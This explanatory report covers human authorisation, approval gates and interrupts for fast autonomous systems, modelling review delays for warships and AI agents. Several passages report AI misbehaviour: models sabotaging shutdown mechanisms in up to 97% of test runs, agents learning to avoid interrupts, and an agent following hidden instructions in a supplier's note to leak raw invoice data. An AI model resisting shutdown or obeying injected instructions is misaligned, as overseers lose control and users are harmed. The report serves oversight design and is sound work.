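# Human authorisation and default readiness settings in stopping fast autonomous systems

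## What an interrupt, an authorisation and a readiness setting are

Autonomous systems act without a person directing each action. Some, such as homing missiles and certain kinds of AI software, act so fast that the damage can be complete before anyone has decided to stop them. Whether a stop comes in time depends partly on the technology. It also depends on who has to approve the stop and what state the system or its crew waits in until then, both of which people decide beforehand. Two invented cases introduce the terms.

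A warship's radar detects an anti-ship missile 24 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres a second, which means it will hit in 80 seconds. The crew on watch know how to fire the ship's interceptor missiles, but standing orders reserve that decision for the captain, who is two decks up. Before they fire, someone has to find the captain, explain the situation and get approval.

An engineer has asked an AI agent to clear old log files off a company's server. An AI agent is a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) that can use tools, such as a command line or a web browser, over many steps without an instruction for each. This one has misread a folder name and is deleting customer records at fifty files a second. The engineer can see this happening, but company policy allows only the duty manager to halt a job on that server, because a halt at the wrong moment can corrupt the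 database. The duty manager takes four minutes to answer the phone and another thirty seconds to agree, and in that time the agent deletes 13,500 files.

An *interrupt* is an act that ends or suspends a fast system's action before it is complete. The engineer wants to halt the company's own software, while the crew want to shoot down somebody else's missile. Both interrupts are *human-gated*, meaning they take effect only after a person with the authority approves them, and until then the action continues. The *authorisation delay* is the time between recognising that an interrupt is needed and receiving permission to carry it out, which for the engineer was four and a half minutes.

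The captain could have told the watch that morning to fire at anything fast and low on a collision course. This would have been *pre-authorisation*, which is approval given in advance for a defined class of situations, so that nobody needs a further order when one arises. Or the captain could have switched a defensive gun to a mode in which it fires by itself at anything above a certain speed on a certain course. This would have been an *automatic interrupt*, which acts when a preset condition is met, without approval at that moment. The engineer could have set up an automatic interrupt too, such as a small script that kills any job deleting more than a hundred files a minute.

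A *readiness setting* is the default state in which people leave a system or crew, and it determines what they may do without a further order. For air defence units, the main one is the *weapons control status*, a standing order (hold, tight or free) on which targets they may fire at. For AI agent products, it is the *permission mode*, which determines which actions the agent needs a person's approval for.

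The permission mode belongs to the software around the model, which engineers call the harness. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, treat approval gates and permissions as parts of harness design, separate from the model's own abilities. The same model can therefore need approval for every command on one machine and for none on another. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 documented incidents with deployed agents, counting chatbots as agents. They concluded that what a person can see, stop and undo depends heavily on how someone configured the agent at deployment. They inferred this from published reports of different incidents, which is weaker evidence than running one model under two settings, but it fits how the products work.

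### What happens when nobody answers

The engineer could also have set the agent to ask before deleting anything. That would have been an *approval gate*, a point at which the system waits for a person's approval before acting. An approval gate is easy to confuse with a human-gated interrupt because both need a person's approval, but they differ when nobody responds. If the duty manager never picks up the phone, the agent deletes nothing at an approval gate, whereas under a human-gated interrupt it keeps deleting until no files are left.

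This difference is easy to miss in software developers' vocabulary. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, has a function called "interrupt" that pauses an agent's run at a chosen point, saves its state and "waits indefinitely" for someone to resume it. This report calls that an approval gate and uses "interrupt" only for stopping something already under way.

Work stops while an agent waits at a gate, and conditions may change in the meantime. LangChain advises developers to re-read prices, stock levels and policies after a long pause, before the agent does anything that changes them. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for a control layer between agents and the systems they act on, treats a person's approval as new information. The software then checks the suspended action against its rules a second time rather than releasing it directly. An action can also leave the waiting state because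 a timeout expires.

Timeouts let a designer choose what happens when a user does not reply. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for people who build agents, gives three options for when a set number of minutes has passed without a reply: ask again, go ahead with a safe default, or abort. It also describes a "soft gate", at which the agent proceeds but notifies the user, who can undo the result. A soft gate is not really a gate, because the agent proceeds even if the user says nothing. One of the handbook's examples is sending an email, which is hard to take back once sent.

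Writers on automation usually make a related distinction between a *human in the loop*, who must approve each action, and a *human on the loop*, who watches a system act and may veto or halt it. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) makes a similar distinction without using those terms. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself, but its operators can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

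Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) point out in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that a veto exists only if somebody is directly supervising the weapon and has both the time and a mechanism to intervene. A supervisor with a stop button but only two seconds to use it has no real veto, even if the system is described as having a human on the loop.

### How one rule can be both cautious and dangerous

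The captain's permission is an approval gate for the warship's own weapon, which stays in its launcher until the captain answers. It is also a human-gated interrupt for the incoming missile, which keeps coming whether or not the captain answers.

Requiring the captain's permission to fire is reasonable because the radar contact might be an airliner or a friendly jet with a broken transponder, and a second person may catch the error. Firing on either would be a *wrongful interrupt*, one made without good cause. An engineer who killed a harmless backup halfway through would be making the same kind of error. The rule protects friendly aircraft but delays the interception of a real missile, so calling it "the safe option" describes only the first effect. Which effect is larger depends on how often real missiles and false alarms occur, how many errors the captain would catch, and how long the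 captain takes.

The 2012 version of the Department of Defense directive, since replaced, treated the absence of a human command differently depending on the situation. A semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform was not to select new targets by itself if it lost communications. Holding fire is plainly the careful choice for an aircraft hunting vehicles far from its base, but it may not be for a ship under missile attack. The directive therefore allowed human-supervised systems to select and engage targets, other than people, in local defence against attacks that left little time to respond. Under the 2023 version, reducing the consequences of failure does not mean "never engaging targets".

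Agent designers face a version of the same problem. According to *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), too many approval prompts lead users to click "approve" by reflex, while too few allow irreversible damage. The remedy it describes is to sort actions by how reversible they are and how much harm they could do. Fixed rules then block the worst actions and allow the mildest, and a person reviews the rest. But if the rules wrongly class deletion in a certain folder as mild, the agent can delete files there without a person reviewing the action.

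Pre-authorisation can apply to the agent's action or to the interrupt. Letting mild actions through without approval pre-authorises the action, so the agent can do more before anyone looks. Telling an engineer "you may halt any job that is deleting customer records" pre-authorises the interrupt, so the engineer can stop the agent sooner. If a company pre-authorises only the actions, its agents can proceed without approval while its engineers must still wait for the duty manager before stopping them.

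### The six steps of an interrupt

An interrupt has six steps. The timings below, like the cases, are invented and only show how the times for each step add up.

| Step | Warship | AI agent | With pre-authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Radar operator confirms the contact: 10 s | Engineer notices the deletions: 60 s | Remains |
| Judgement | Crew decide it is a hostile missile: 15 s | Engineer decides these files should not go: 30 s | Remains |
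| Reaching the person with authority | Someone finds the captain: 20 s | Duty manager answers the phone: 240 s | Removed |
| Permission | Captain listens and agrees: 15 s | Duty manager listens and agrees: 30 s | Removed |
| Transmission | Order reaches the launcher: 5 s | Stop command reaches the agent: 2 s | Remains |
| Completion of in-flight actions | Interceptor flies out while the missile closes: 25 s | Storage service works through queued deletions: 10 s | Remains |
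| Total | 90 s | 372 s | 55 s and 102 s |

The crew has 80 seconds to save the ship. If they must ask for authorisation, the ship is lost, but if they don't have to ask, they have 25 seconds to spare. In the agent's case, pre-authorisation saves the 13,500 files that would have been lost during the phone call, but 5,100 are still lost, most of them before the engineer has decided what to do.

An *in-flight action* is one already sent when the stop is ordered, which the stop may not cancel. During the agent's last ten seconds, the agent has halted but the storage service is still carrying out requests it received earlier. Changing who may give the order does not shorten this step. On the ship, the interceptor is already on its way if the crew realise too late that the contact is a friendly aircraft. Halting one program also does not necessarily end the whole activity. Perez (2026), in *The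 Law of Stop*, a study of legal powers to halt machines, argues that control over AI agents is spread among so many parties that a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere.

Pre-authorisation also leaves people needing time to detect a problem and judge whether to intervene, which can take up all the time it saves. Perez gives the example of the red stop button beside an escalator, which anyone may press without asking. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the machine, though none of them needed permission to stop it. He died ten days later. This is a single case and an escalator is not a fast system, but it shows that people may not use their right to stop something. Perez adds that the same freedom allows people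 to press the button without cause, and a sudden halt can injure riders.

Trained operators have a different difficulty with the same two steps. Boulanin and colleagues describe the "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which a person who has been passively monitoring a machine cannot regain awareness of the situation quickly enough in an emergency. A pre-authorised operator has to work out what is happening and whether the approval covers it. If the approval covers a vague class of situations ("anything that looks hostile"), a careful officer may well call the captain anyway, which brings back the delay.

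An automatic interrupt also acts without human judgement in the moment, so people have to make the judgement beforehand, when they know less about the case. Boulanin and colleagues report that in existing autonomous defences, people fix in advance where and for how long the system may operate, what types of target it may attack and under what conditions. These systems are used mainly when the time between identifying a target and firing is too short for a person to respond, as with incoming missiles. Such limits can also act as interrupts on the weapon itself. Under the 2023 Department of Defense directive, a system that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area must terminate it or obtain further input from an operator before continuing. Termination is an automatic interrupt and the requirement for further input is an approval gate. Under either one, firing stops if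 the operator gives no input.

### Where the evidence comes from

Invented timings cannot show how long these steps take in practice, or how many mistakes the permission step prevents. Given assumptions about both, mathematical models can show when delegating authority in advance is worthwhile. Experiments measure how people approve, veto and take over, often in simulations. Military manuals and product documentation set out the defaults and who may change them, but a written default is weak evidence of what a tired crew or a hurried programmer does. Usage logs and surveys are better evidence. Reports on mistaken shootings and software failures sometimes reconstruct events minute by minute, but a stop that worked at once seldom leads to an inquiry, so failures are overrepresented. Wang and colleagues found that reports in public databases of AI incidents rarely record approval requirements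 consistently, and they could sort the agents' autonomy into only two bands, low and high.

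## Models of delay and of when advance authority pays

An approval step is worth the delay if the mistakes it prevents would do more harm than the system does while people wait. Human factors, the study of how people work with machines, already has a similar comparison. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a simple test for whether a person or a machine should respond to a possible failure. The designer estimates how likely a failure is and how often the person and the machine would each miss a real failure or react to a false one, puts a value on right and wrong decisions, and assigns the response to whichever has the higher expected value. The test leaves out time, so it would have to be extended to cover a system that does damage while someone is deciding.

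### How much delay a review is worth

The extension below is an illustration made for this report, and its figures are invented. A monitoring program raises an alarm about a company's AI agent. The alarm is real with probability *p*, in which case the agent is doing *h* dollars of harm a second. Otherwise the alarm is false, and halting the agent would be a wrongful interrupt costing *F* dollars in lost work. A reviewer takes *d* seconds to decide and catches a share *q* of the false alarms.

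If the halt has to wait for the reviewer, the company pays for the harm done during the review of real alarms, and for the false alarms that the reviewer fails to catch. The expected cost per alarm is

*p·h·d* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*F*

An automatic halt has no review delay, but every false alarm becomes a wrongful interrupt, so the expected cost is

(1 − *p*)*F*

The two are equal when

*d* = (1 − *p*)*qF* / (*p·h*)

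The numerator is the average loss that review prevents per alarm, and the denominator is the loss that each second of review adds. Detection, transmission and in-flight actions take the same time under both arrangements, so they cancel out.

Suppose one alarm in ten is real, the reviewer catches 90% of the false ones, a wrongful halt costs $20,000 and a harmful agent does $1,000 of damage a second. The break-even delay is then 162 seconds. A one-minute review costs $7,800 per alarm on average, compared with $18,000 for an automatic halt. If the review takes 270 seconds, as the call to the duty manager did in the earlier example, its average cost rises to $28,800 and the automatic halt is cheaper.

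The result is sensitive to *p*. The break-even delay is only 18 seconds if half of all alarms are real, but almost 30 minutes if one in a hundred is real. The result also depends on *q*, which is zero for a reviewer who approves every halt by reflex, so any delay for that reviewer is wasted.

Reviewers also make the opposite mistake and reject real alarms. Call the chance of this *r*, and let *L* be the loss if nobody ever stops the agent. The break-even delay becomes

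*d* = [(1 − *p*)*qF*/*p* − *rL*] / [(1 − *r*)*h*]

This break-even delay is shorter than the original 162 seconds whenever a harmful agent, left alone, would run for longer than that. If it would run for half an hour, *L* is $1.8 million. The break-even delay then falls to 76 seconds if the reviewer rejects 5% of real alarms, and to zero at 9%. Above 9%, even an instant review does more harm than good.

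The break-even delay is the longest review worth having, but the best review is shorter. Suppose again that the reviewer never rejects a real alarm, and that each 20 seconds of checking catches half of the remaining false alarms. Each 20-second period adds $2,000 in expected harm. The first period saves $9,000, the second $4,500 and the third $2,250. The fourth would save only $1,125, less than the harm it adds, so the reviewer should decide after a minute.

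A designer can enforce such a limit. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) reproduces a ten-level scale of automation. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level six, the computer carries it out unless the human vetoes it within a restricted time. If a halt is set at level five and the reviewer is at lunch, the harmful agent can run for its full half hour. At level six, with a one-minute window, the halt goes ahead without the reviewer and the harm stops at $60,000. However, halts triggered by false alarms also go ahead when the reviewer is away.

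### When a second person has to agree

If the company pre-authorises the engineer to halt the agent, it gives up only the duty manager's check. The loss depends on how much that check adds to the engineer's own.

If 10 of 100 alarms are real and the engineer correctly dismisses 72 of the 90 false ones, the manager hears about 28 cases, 10 of them real. The odds that a case is false have dropped from 9:1 to 1.8:1. Even if the manager catches 90% of the remaining false alarms, the call is worth a delay of only 32 seconds. If the manager catches only half of them, because some cases that fooled the engineer also fool the manager, it is worth 18 seconds. The manager in the example took 270 seconds, so on these figures it is much better to let the engineer act alone.

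Calling the manager would make sense with other figures. If a wrongful halt could corrupt the database and cost $500,000, it is worth waiting up to thirteen and a half minutes for a manager who catches 90% of the remaining errors. The manager may also know something the engineer doesn't, for instance that the deletions are part of a planned clean-up. In general, though, the better the first person's judgement, the less delay a second approval can justify.

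### What happens when approvals queue

A reviewer who needs one minute per alarm does not necessarily answer in one minute, because other alarms may be waiting. The simplest model in queueing theory has a single reviewer who takes alerts in order of arrival. Alerts come in at random and independently of one another, and the time each one takes also varies at random around an average. The mean time from an alert's arrival to its decision is then

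1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

For a reviewer who can handle 60 alerts an hour, the costs in the earlier example become:

| Alerts an hour | Mean time to a decision | Cost per alert with review | Cost per alert if automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 minutes | $13,800 | $18,000 |
| 50 | 6 minutes | $37,800 | $18,000 |
| 58 | 30 minutes | $181,800 | $18,000 |

At 30 alerts an hour, the review is worthwhile because its two-minute delay is less than the break-even delay of 162 seconds. It stops being worthwhile at about 38 alerts an hour, when the reviewer is still idle more than a third of the time, so it is not worthwhile at 50 or 58. If the reviewer rejects one real alarm in twenty, the threshold falls to about 12 alerts an hour.

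Advance authority shortens the queue, so it also speeds up the cases it doesn't cover. If the company approves automatic halts for the clearest 20 of the 50 hourly alerts, the other 30 wait two minutes on average instead of six. A second reviewer would cut the mean time further, to about 73 seconds at 50 alerts an hour, but would cost another salary.

The model probably overestimates how well human review works. Alerts in a real emergency tend to arrive in bursts, since one malfunction can set off many alarms, and a burst makes the queue longest just when stopping is most urgent. A hurried reviewer may also catch fewer mistakes. Only experiments can show how quickly and how well people decide.

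### Deadlines

A cost in dollars per second suits an agent that is deleting files. But a missile does all its damage when it arrives, so interception depends on whether every step fits into the time available.

Suppose radar detects a missile 20 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres a second, and the ship's interceptors cannot engage anything closer than 2 kilometres. The missile covers the 18 kilometres in between in 60 seconds, so all six steps of the interrupt must fit into that minute. In the earlier warship example, the steps other than authorisation took 55 seconds, which would leave 5 seconds for the captain's authorisation, but finding and persuading the captain took 35.

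Whether pre-authorisation helps depends on the detection range and the missile's speed. Detection at 40 kilometres would leave the crew 127 seconds, enough to ask permission. If the missile were three times as fast and detected at 20 kilometres, they would have 20 seconds, and pre-authorisation would save them only if they could also shorten the other steps.

When harm builds up steadily, only the mean delay matters, because quick answers make up for slow ones. With a deadline, the mean can mislead, because early answers don't make up for a late one that loses the ship. If a captain took 5 seconds on average, with the random variation used in the queueing model, 37% of the answers would still miss a 5-second deadline.

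If the captain can never answer in time, requiring permission is in effect an order not to fire. The length of the delay no longer matters, and the choice depends on *p*, the probability that the contact is a missile. Firing without permission is better if *p* times the loss of the ship exceeds (1 − *p*) times the loss of a friendly or civilian aircraft. If the two losses are equally bad, the ship should fire only when the contact is more likely than not to be a missile. A peacetime commander with airliners overhead every hour may reasonably keep the rule, but must then accept that the ship will not be defended against a surprise attack.

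### The off-switch game

So far the reviewer's error rates have been fixed. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a paper from AI research, uses a small game that shows more about where the value of asking a person comes from. The paper sets out to explain why a machine might allow people to switch it off, but its reasoning applies to any choice between acting at once and asking first.

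A robot aims to do what is best for a human but is uncertain whether an action it is considering would help or hurt. It can act immediately, bypassing the human, or switch itself off, which is worth zero. It can also announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off, which amounts to an approval gate.

If the human always chooses correctly, asking is never worse than the alternatives, because the human allows the good actions and stops the bad ones. Asking is strictly better as long as the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Suppose an action is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and does damage worth 20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. Asking a perfect human is worth 8 on average, because the human prevents the damage.

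If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, regardless of the stakes, some good actions are blocked, some bad ones go ahead, and the value of asking falls to 8 − 12*e*. At an error rate of one in three, asking is worth the same as acting at once, and above that it is worth less. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

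Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model of human error, in which people go wrong mainly when little is at stake. They also assume that the robot's uncertainty about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The gain from asking, compared with the better of the other two options, is then

*σ*² × (how strongly the human's approval tracks the action's value) − |*μ*| × (probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess)

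The first term is the benefit of consulting someone who knows more, and the second is the loss from being overruled by someone whose choices are unrelated to the merits. A very uncertain robot gains a lot from asking a person with good judgement, while a robot that is confident and right gains little and can lose by asking. If the human's answers are random, asking can never beat the best alternative.

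This shows a weakness in judging reviewers by *q* alone. A reviewer who rejects half of all alarms at random catches half of the false ones but also rejects half of the real ones. The case for an approval step depends on how well the reviewer can tell real alarms from false ones.

The game has two limitations that matter for fast systems. First, it assumes that waiting causes no loss. Any loss from delay has to be subtracted from the value of asking, so in the invented example even a perfect human is not worth consulting once that loss exceeds 4. Second, its model of human error is narrow. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, on the ground that the original assumptions about both are typically unrealistic. In the general version, the robot's best choice depends on five statistics. Neither paper measured how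 often real supervisors are wrong.

Making a machine less certain can make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants defers to a human more readily but produces less value, and that the loss grows with the number of actions available to it. An overconfident robot has little incentive to accept correction.

### Machines that learn from being stopped

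If the machine is still learning, repeated interrupts can also teach it to avoid them. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a worker shuts the robot down and carries it in. The robot may learn to stay indoors, although its owners wanted the outdoor work more. In a worse case, a machine might learn to disable its stop button.

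Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, it behaves as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error, has this property under certain conditions, because it values each action by the best step that could follow, even if an interrupt forces a different one. Sarsa, a related method, uses the step the agent actually takes, so interrupts distort what it learns, but a small change to its update rule fixes this. Both proofs require a finite environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other and keeps trying every action. Constant interruption would prevent that exploration, so the agent must ignore some stop commands early on, with the chance of obeying rising towards certainty over time. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*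 (2017) keeps the same requirement in a version for several agents. The guarantee concerns eventual behaviour and allows some stops to fail during learning, so it is of little use to an operator who needs one particular stop to work within seconds. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether every learning method can be made safely interruptible.

### Stops that people can easily reverse

The loss from a wrongful interrupt, *F*, depends partly on how the system is designed. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that when restarting is slow and expensive, people avoid emergency stops and instead let a doubtful process continue or find an unofficial way around it. On this view, a slow and expensive restart causes delay even where nobody needs permission to stop the system, because the operator hesitates.

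Herrmann supports this argument with examples, not measurements. Perez cites an aviation figure that is at least consistent with it. The rules require crews to break off an unstable landing approach, climb away and try again, yet crews do so in only about 3% of cases. Possible reasons include the trouble of flying the approach again and confidence that the landing will work out, but the figure is not evidence for one over the other.

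Herrmann's alternative is an "intervention", which is limited in time or to a single case and leaves the system ready to resume. His main example is a truck's brake assistant. It may brake unnecessarily when a car joins the motorway close in front, so some drivers switch it off, and some of them forget to switch it back on. An intervention button would suspend the assistant for a preset time, after which it would switch back on and signal that it had done so. In another example, a driver pauses automatic parking while a group of children walks past.

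The break-even formula favours advance authority more when a wrongful halt costs less. If a wrongful halt costs $2,000 instead of $20,000, a review is worth a delay of only 16 seconds. Pausing the agent offers a third option, in which the monitoring program suspends the agent immediately and the reviewer then decides whether to end the job or let it continue. If keeping a harmless agent waiting costs $20 a second and the review takes six minutes, the average cost per alarm is $8,280 with a pause, compared with $37,800 if the agent keeps running during the review and $18,000 if every alarm leads to a full halt.

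Pausing first is cheaper than reviewing first whenever (1 − *p*) times the cost of a second's pause is less than *p·h*. The length of the review doesn't affect this comparison. In the example, pausing first is cheaper as long as a pause costs less than $111 a second. Pausing first works because it turns a human-gated interrupt into an approval gate, so the agent stays stopped if the reviewer never answers.

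That advantage disappears if the pause expires by itself. Automatic resumption makes sense for a brake assistant, which protects people while it is running. But an agent that was paused while deleting customer records would start deleting them again. Pausing is also not always possible or safe. Nobody can pause an incoming missile or undo an airliner's destruction, and Perez points out that abruptly halting a chemical plant can cause the release that the halt was meant to prevent, so operators have to shut the plant down in a set order.

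### If the stop fails or the odds are wrong

All these calculations assume that the system obeys the stop. For AI agents, the evidence is limited and mixed. Perez describes experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. To finish a task, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. The tests were artificial, and Perez notes that no figures exist for how often this happens in real use. In a benchmark built from more realistic, harmless situations, the rate of resisting shutdown was about 16%.

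In the running example, a 5% chance that the stop fails would add $9,000 to the average cost of an alarm, whoever approves the stop, and would raise the break-even delay only from 162 to 171 seconds. Faster approval therefore does little to reduce this risk, unless the agent uses the delay to get around the stop. Placing the stop outside the model is a better remedy. As Perez explains, a model's output has an effect only when the surrounding program carries it out, so withdrawing the program's passwords or cutting its connection works whatever the model produces.

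An agent can also obey too readily. Perez reports a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had copied the owner's display name. Giving more people the authority to stop a system saves time, but the system then needs a quick way to check who they are.

The other large assumption is that somebody knows *p*, which depends on how common real emergencies are as well as on how good the detector is. Suppose 10 jobs in 100,000 are harmful, and the monitoring program flags all of them along with 90 harmless ones. One alarm in ten is then real, as in the example. If the number of harmful jobs doubles to 20 while the program stays the same, the break-even delay falls from 162 seconds to 81. A two-minute review that used to be worthwhile now costs more than it saves, and with so few real cases the company might need months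 to notice.

For this reason, a single fixed rule may be wrong part of the time. Inagaki argues that designers should decide who does what and when, with control passing between people and machines as conditions change. Airliners already have a simple version of this for alarms. If an engine catches fire during take-off, the fire bell may stay silent until the aircraft reaches about 400 feet, or until some 25 seconds after it passes the speed at which the pilot must decide whether to abort. Past that speed, stopping on the runway can be more dangerous than flying with the fire, so an alarm that would have justified aborting a few seconds earlier could prompt the pilot to abort wrongly.

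## Experiments on how people approve, veto and take over

Experiments can supply the delays and error rates for the break-even formulas. Researchers have run them with drone operators, drivers and, more recently, people supervising AI agents. In most of these experiments, the participant already has the authority to act, so the measured times include noticing and judging but not waiting for someone else's permission.

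### Drone operators

Drone control researchers call having a human in the loop *management by consent* and having a human on the loop *management by exception*. Management by exception ought to let one person handle more aircraft, because no aircraft has to wait for approval.

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) examined how much software support helps an operator managing four simulated drones. The drones had to destroy a list of targets within a limited period. Slides from an MIT course describe the four levels of support used in the experiment. At the lowest level, the operator read tables of text and controlled the drones step by step. The next level showed the same information on a timeline, and the one above it added recommendations about bottlenecks. At the highest level, the software managed by exception.

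Cummings and Mitchell report that in earlier simulations one person could control from 1 to 12 aircraft, depending on the study and on how autonomous the aircraft were. These figures are too high if they ignore the time aircraft spend waiting for the person's attention. Suppose each aircraft needs one minute of attention and can then fly alone for ten. One person could look after eleven of them in turn. If the person also needs two minutes to notice that an aircraft has a problem and work out what it is, each aircraft takes up three minutes and the number falls to four.

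When Cummings and Mitchell added waiting times to their estimates, the predicted number of aircraft per operator fell by up to 67%. Most of the waiting came from operators losing track of the situation. Under management by exception, operators don't have to approve each action, but the prediction still fell by 36% because they must notice the one that needs a veto. These are predictions from a capacity model, so the 36% is not a rate of missed vetoes. The queueing model in the previous section left out this delay in noticing, because in that model a free reviewer starts on an alert as soon as it arrives.

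### Drivers

Research on cars provides by far the most data on how fast people resume control. In a typical experiment, a simulated car drives itself until it signals the driver to take over or a hazard appears. The researchers then measure how long the driver takes to brake, steer or press a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 such studies with 4,556 participants, about five times as many studies as any earlier review. The mean take-over time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

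Part of this spread comes from the state drivers were in while they waited. Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds on average, and in a handful of studies having their eyes closed added 1.19 seconds. Drivers were a second faster at their second take-over than at their first. They took over about 1.4 seconds sooner after a sound or vibration than after a purely visual signal, although this too comes from only a few studies. People, too, have something like a readiness setting, which on these figures can change their response time by half.

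Drivers also took longer to respond when the situation was less urgent, averaging 2.25 seconds in the most urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent. Zhang and colleagues think that many drivers could respond faster but use any spare time to check their mirrors and settle into position. A slow response in a calm situation is therefore weak evidence that the driver would be slow in an emergency.

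There are better reasons to distrust the fast responses. Take-over time measures how soon the driver acts, not how well, and some of the pooled studies found that drivers braked or steered quickly but dangerously when time was short. The averages also exclude drivers who never reacted. Zhang and colleagues point out that crashes depend on the slowest responses, so a mean of 2.72 seconds is a poor guide to how many drivers would miss a five-second deadline. Almost all the studies took place in simulators, where drivers may feel less need to hurry.

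The 2.72 seconds would not apply to the warship or the deleted customer records even if the figure were exactly right. A driver knows how to drive, can see the road, needs nobody's permission and usually has to choose only between braking and steering. An engineer called to a misbehaving agent has to find out what it was asked to do, what it has done so far and whether the deletions are part of the plan. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a proposal for evaluating agents in banking and similar work, separates *time to acknowledgment* from *time to competent control*. The driving studies mostly measure something close to time to acknowledgment.

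### Checking an agent's work

Diagnosis took much longer in a small study of an agent that looks things up on the web. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked twelve employees of a large technology company to judge whether the agent's finished answers were correct. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could read the agent's log, look at its screenshots and check for themselves in a browser, with a soft limit of five minutes per answer. With the agent's ordinary log, they took 233 seconds on average, about 85 times as long as the average driver took to grab the wheel, and were right 73% of the time.

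The researchers then tried a new display, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and linked each one to the evidence. Participants who caught a wrong answer took 230 seconds to do so, instead of 271. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 77%, but participants who missed an error were more confident in their mistake, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 before. With only twelve participants, all of these differences are uncertain, and the difference in confidence is only just distinguishable from zero.

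The likely cause is a row of green check marks. If the agent's log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a check mark beside it. Psychologists call the tendency to accept an automated aid's suggestions, even when contrary evidence is available, *automation bias*. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. It may well have done so, but with an error in one step.

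Programmers can have the same trouble with an agent's code. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which some code had a blatant defect that made the supplied tests fail, and some had a silent defect that broke an edge case while every visible test passed. Silent defects are harder to catch. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent missed silent defects but still felt confident, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that could have exposed a fault.

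Nobody in these studies was trying to fool the reviewer. People do much worse when someone has tampered with the agent so that it deceives its own user. In an experiment with 303 participants, reported in *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), only 8.6% noticed.

### What the approval prompt shows

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested people at an approval gate, whereas the studies above concern finished work. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent follows hidden instructions in a supplier's note and copies raw invoice rows into a file. It then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so a reviewer who sees only this last step has no reason to refuse.

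Eighty volunteers each made twelve decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
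| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

With the conventional short prompt, people approved more than half of the requests they should have refused. More information helped a lot, though it roughly doubled the time per decision. The last prompt combined existing facts, without adding new ones, into a statement such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", and left the reviewer to compare it with the instructions. People approved fewer unsafe requests with this prompt than with the full log, but the difference could be due to chance (7.9 percentage points, with an interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse). Where the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of these two prompts.

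At an approval gate, the extra 17 seconds between the first prompt and the last only add waiting time. If the agent were already deleting fifty files a second while the reviewer decided whether to halt it, it would delete about 850 more files in those 17 seconds.

People's error rates matter even more than their response times. In the earlier example of a harmful agent that would run for half an hour if nobody stopped it, human review before a halt did more harm than good once the reviewer rejected more than 9% of real alarms. Even with the best prompt, the volunteers let through 24% of the unsafe requests. The comparison is rough because an alarm makes people more alert than a routine request does. Still, a company that wants a person to confirm every halt should first measure how often that person makes the wrong decision.

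Hossain and colleagues also tested the monitoring software behind their prompt as an automatic interrupt that blocked actions by itself. In 120 runs with malicious content, one agent carried out a forbidden action 52 times without the block and 6 times with it. The agent completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks with the block, down from 104 without it. Each check took about 24 milliseconds, compared with half a minute for a person.

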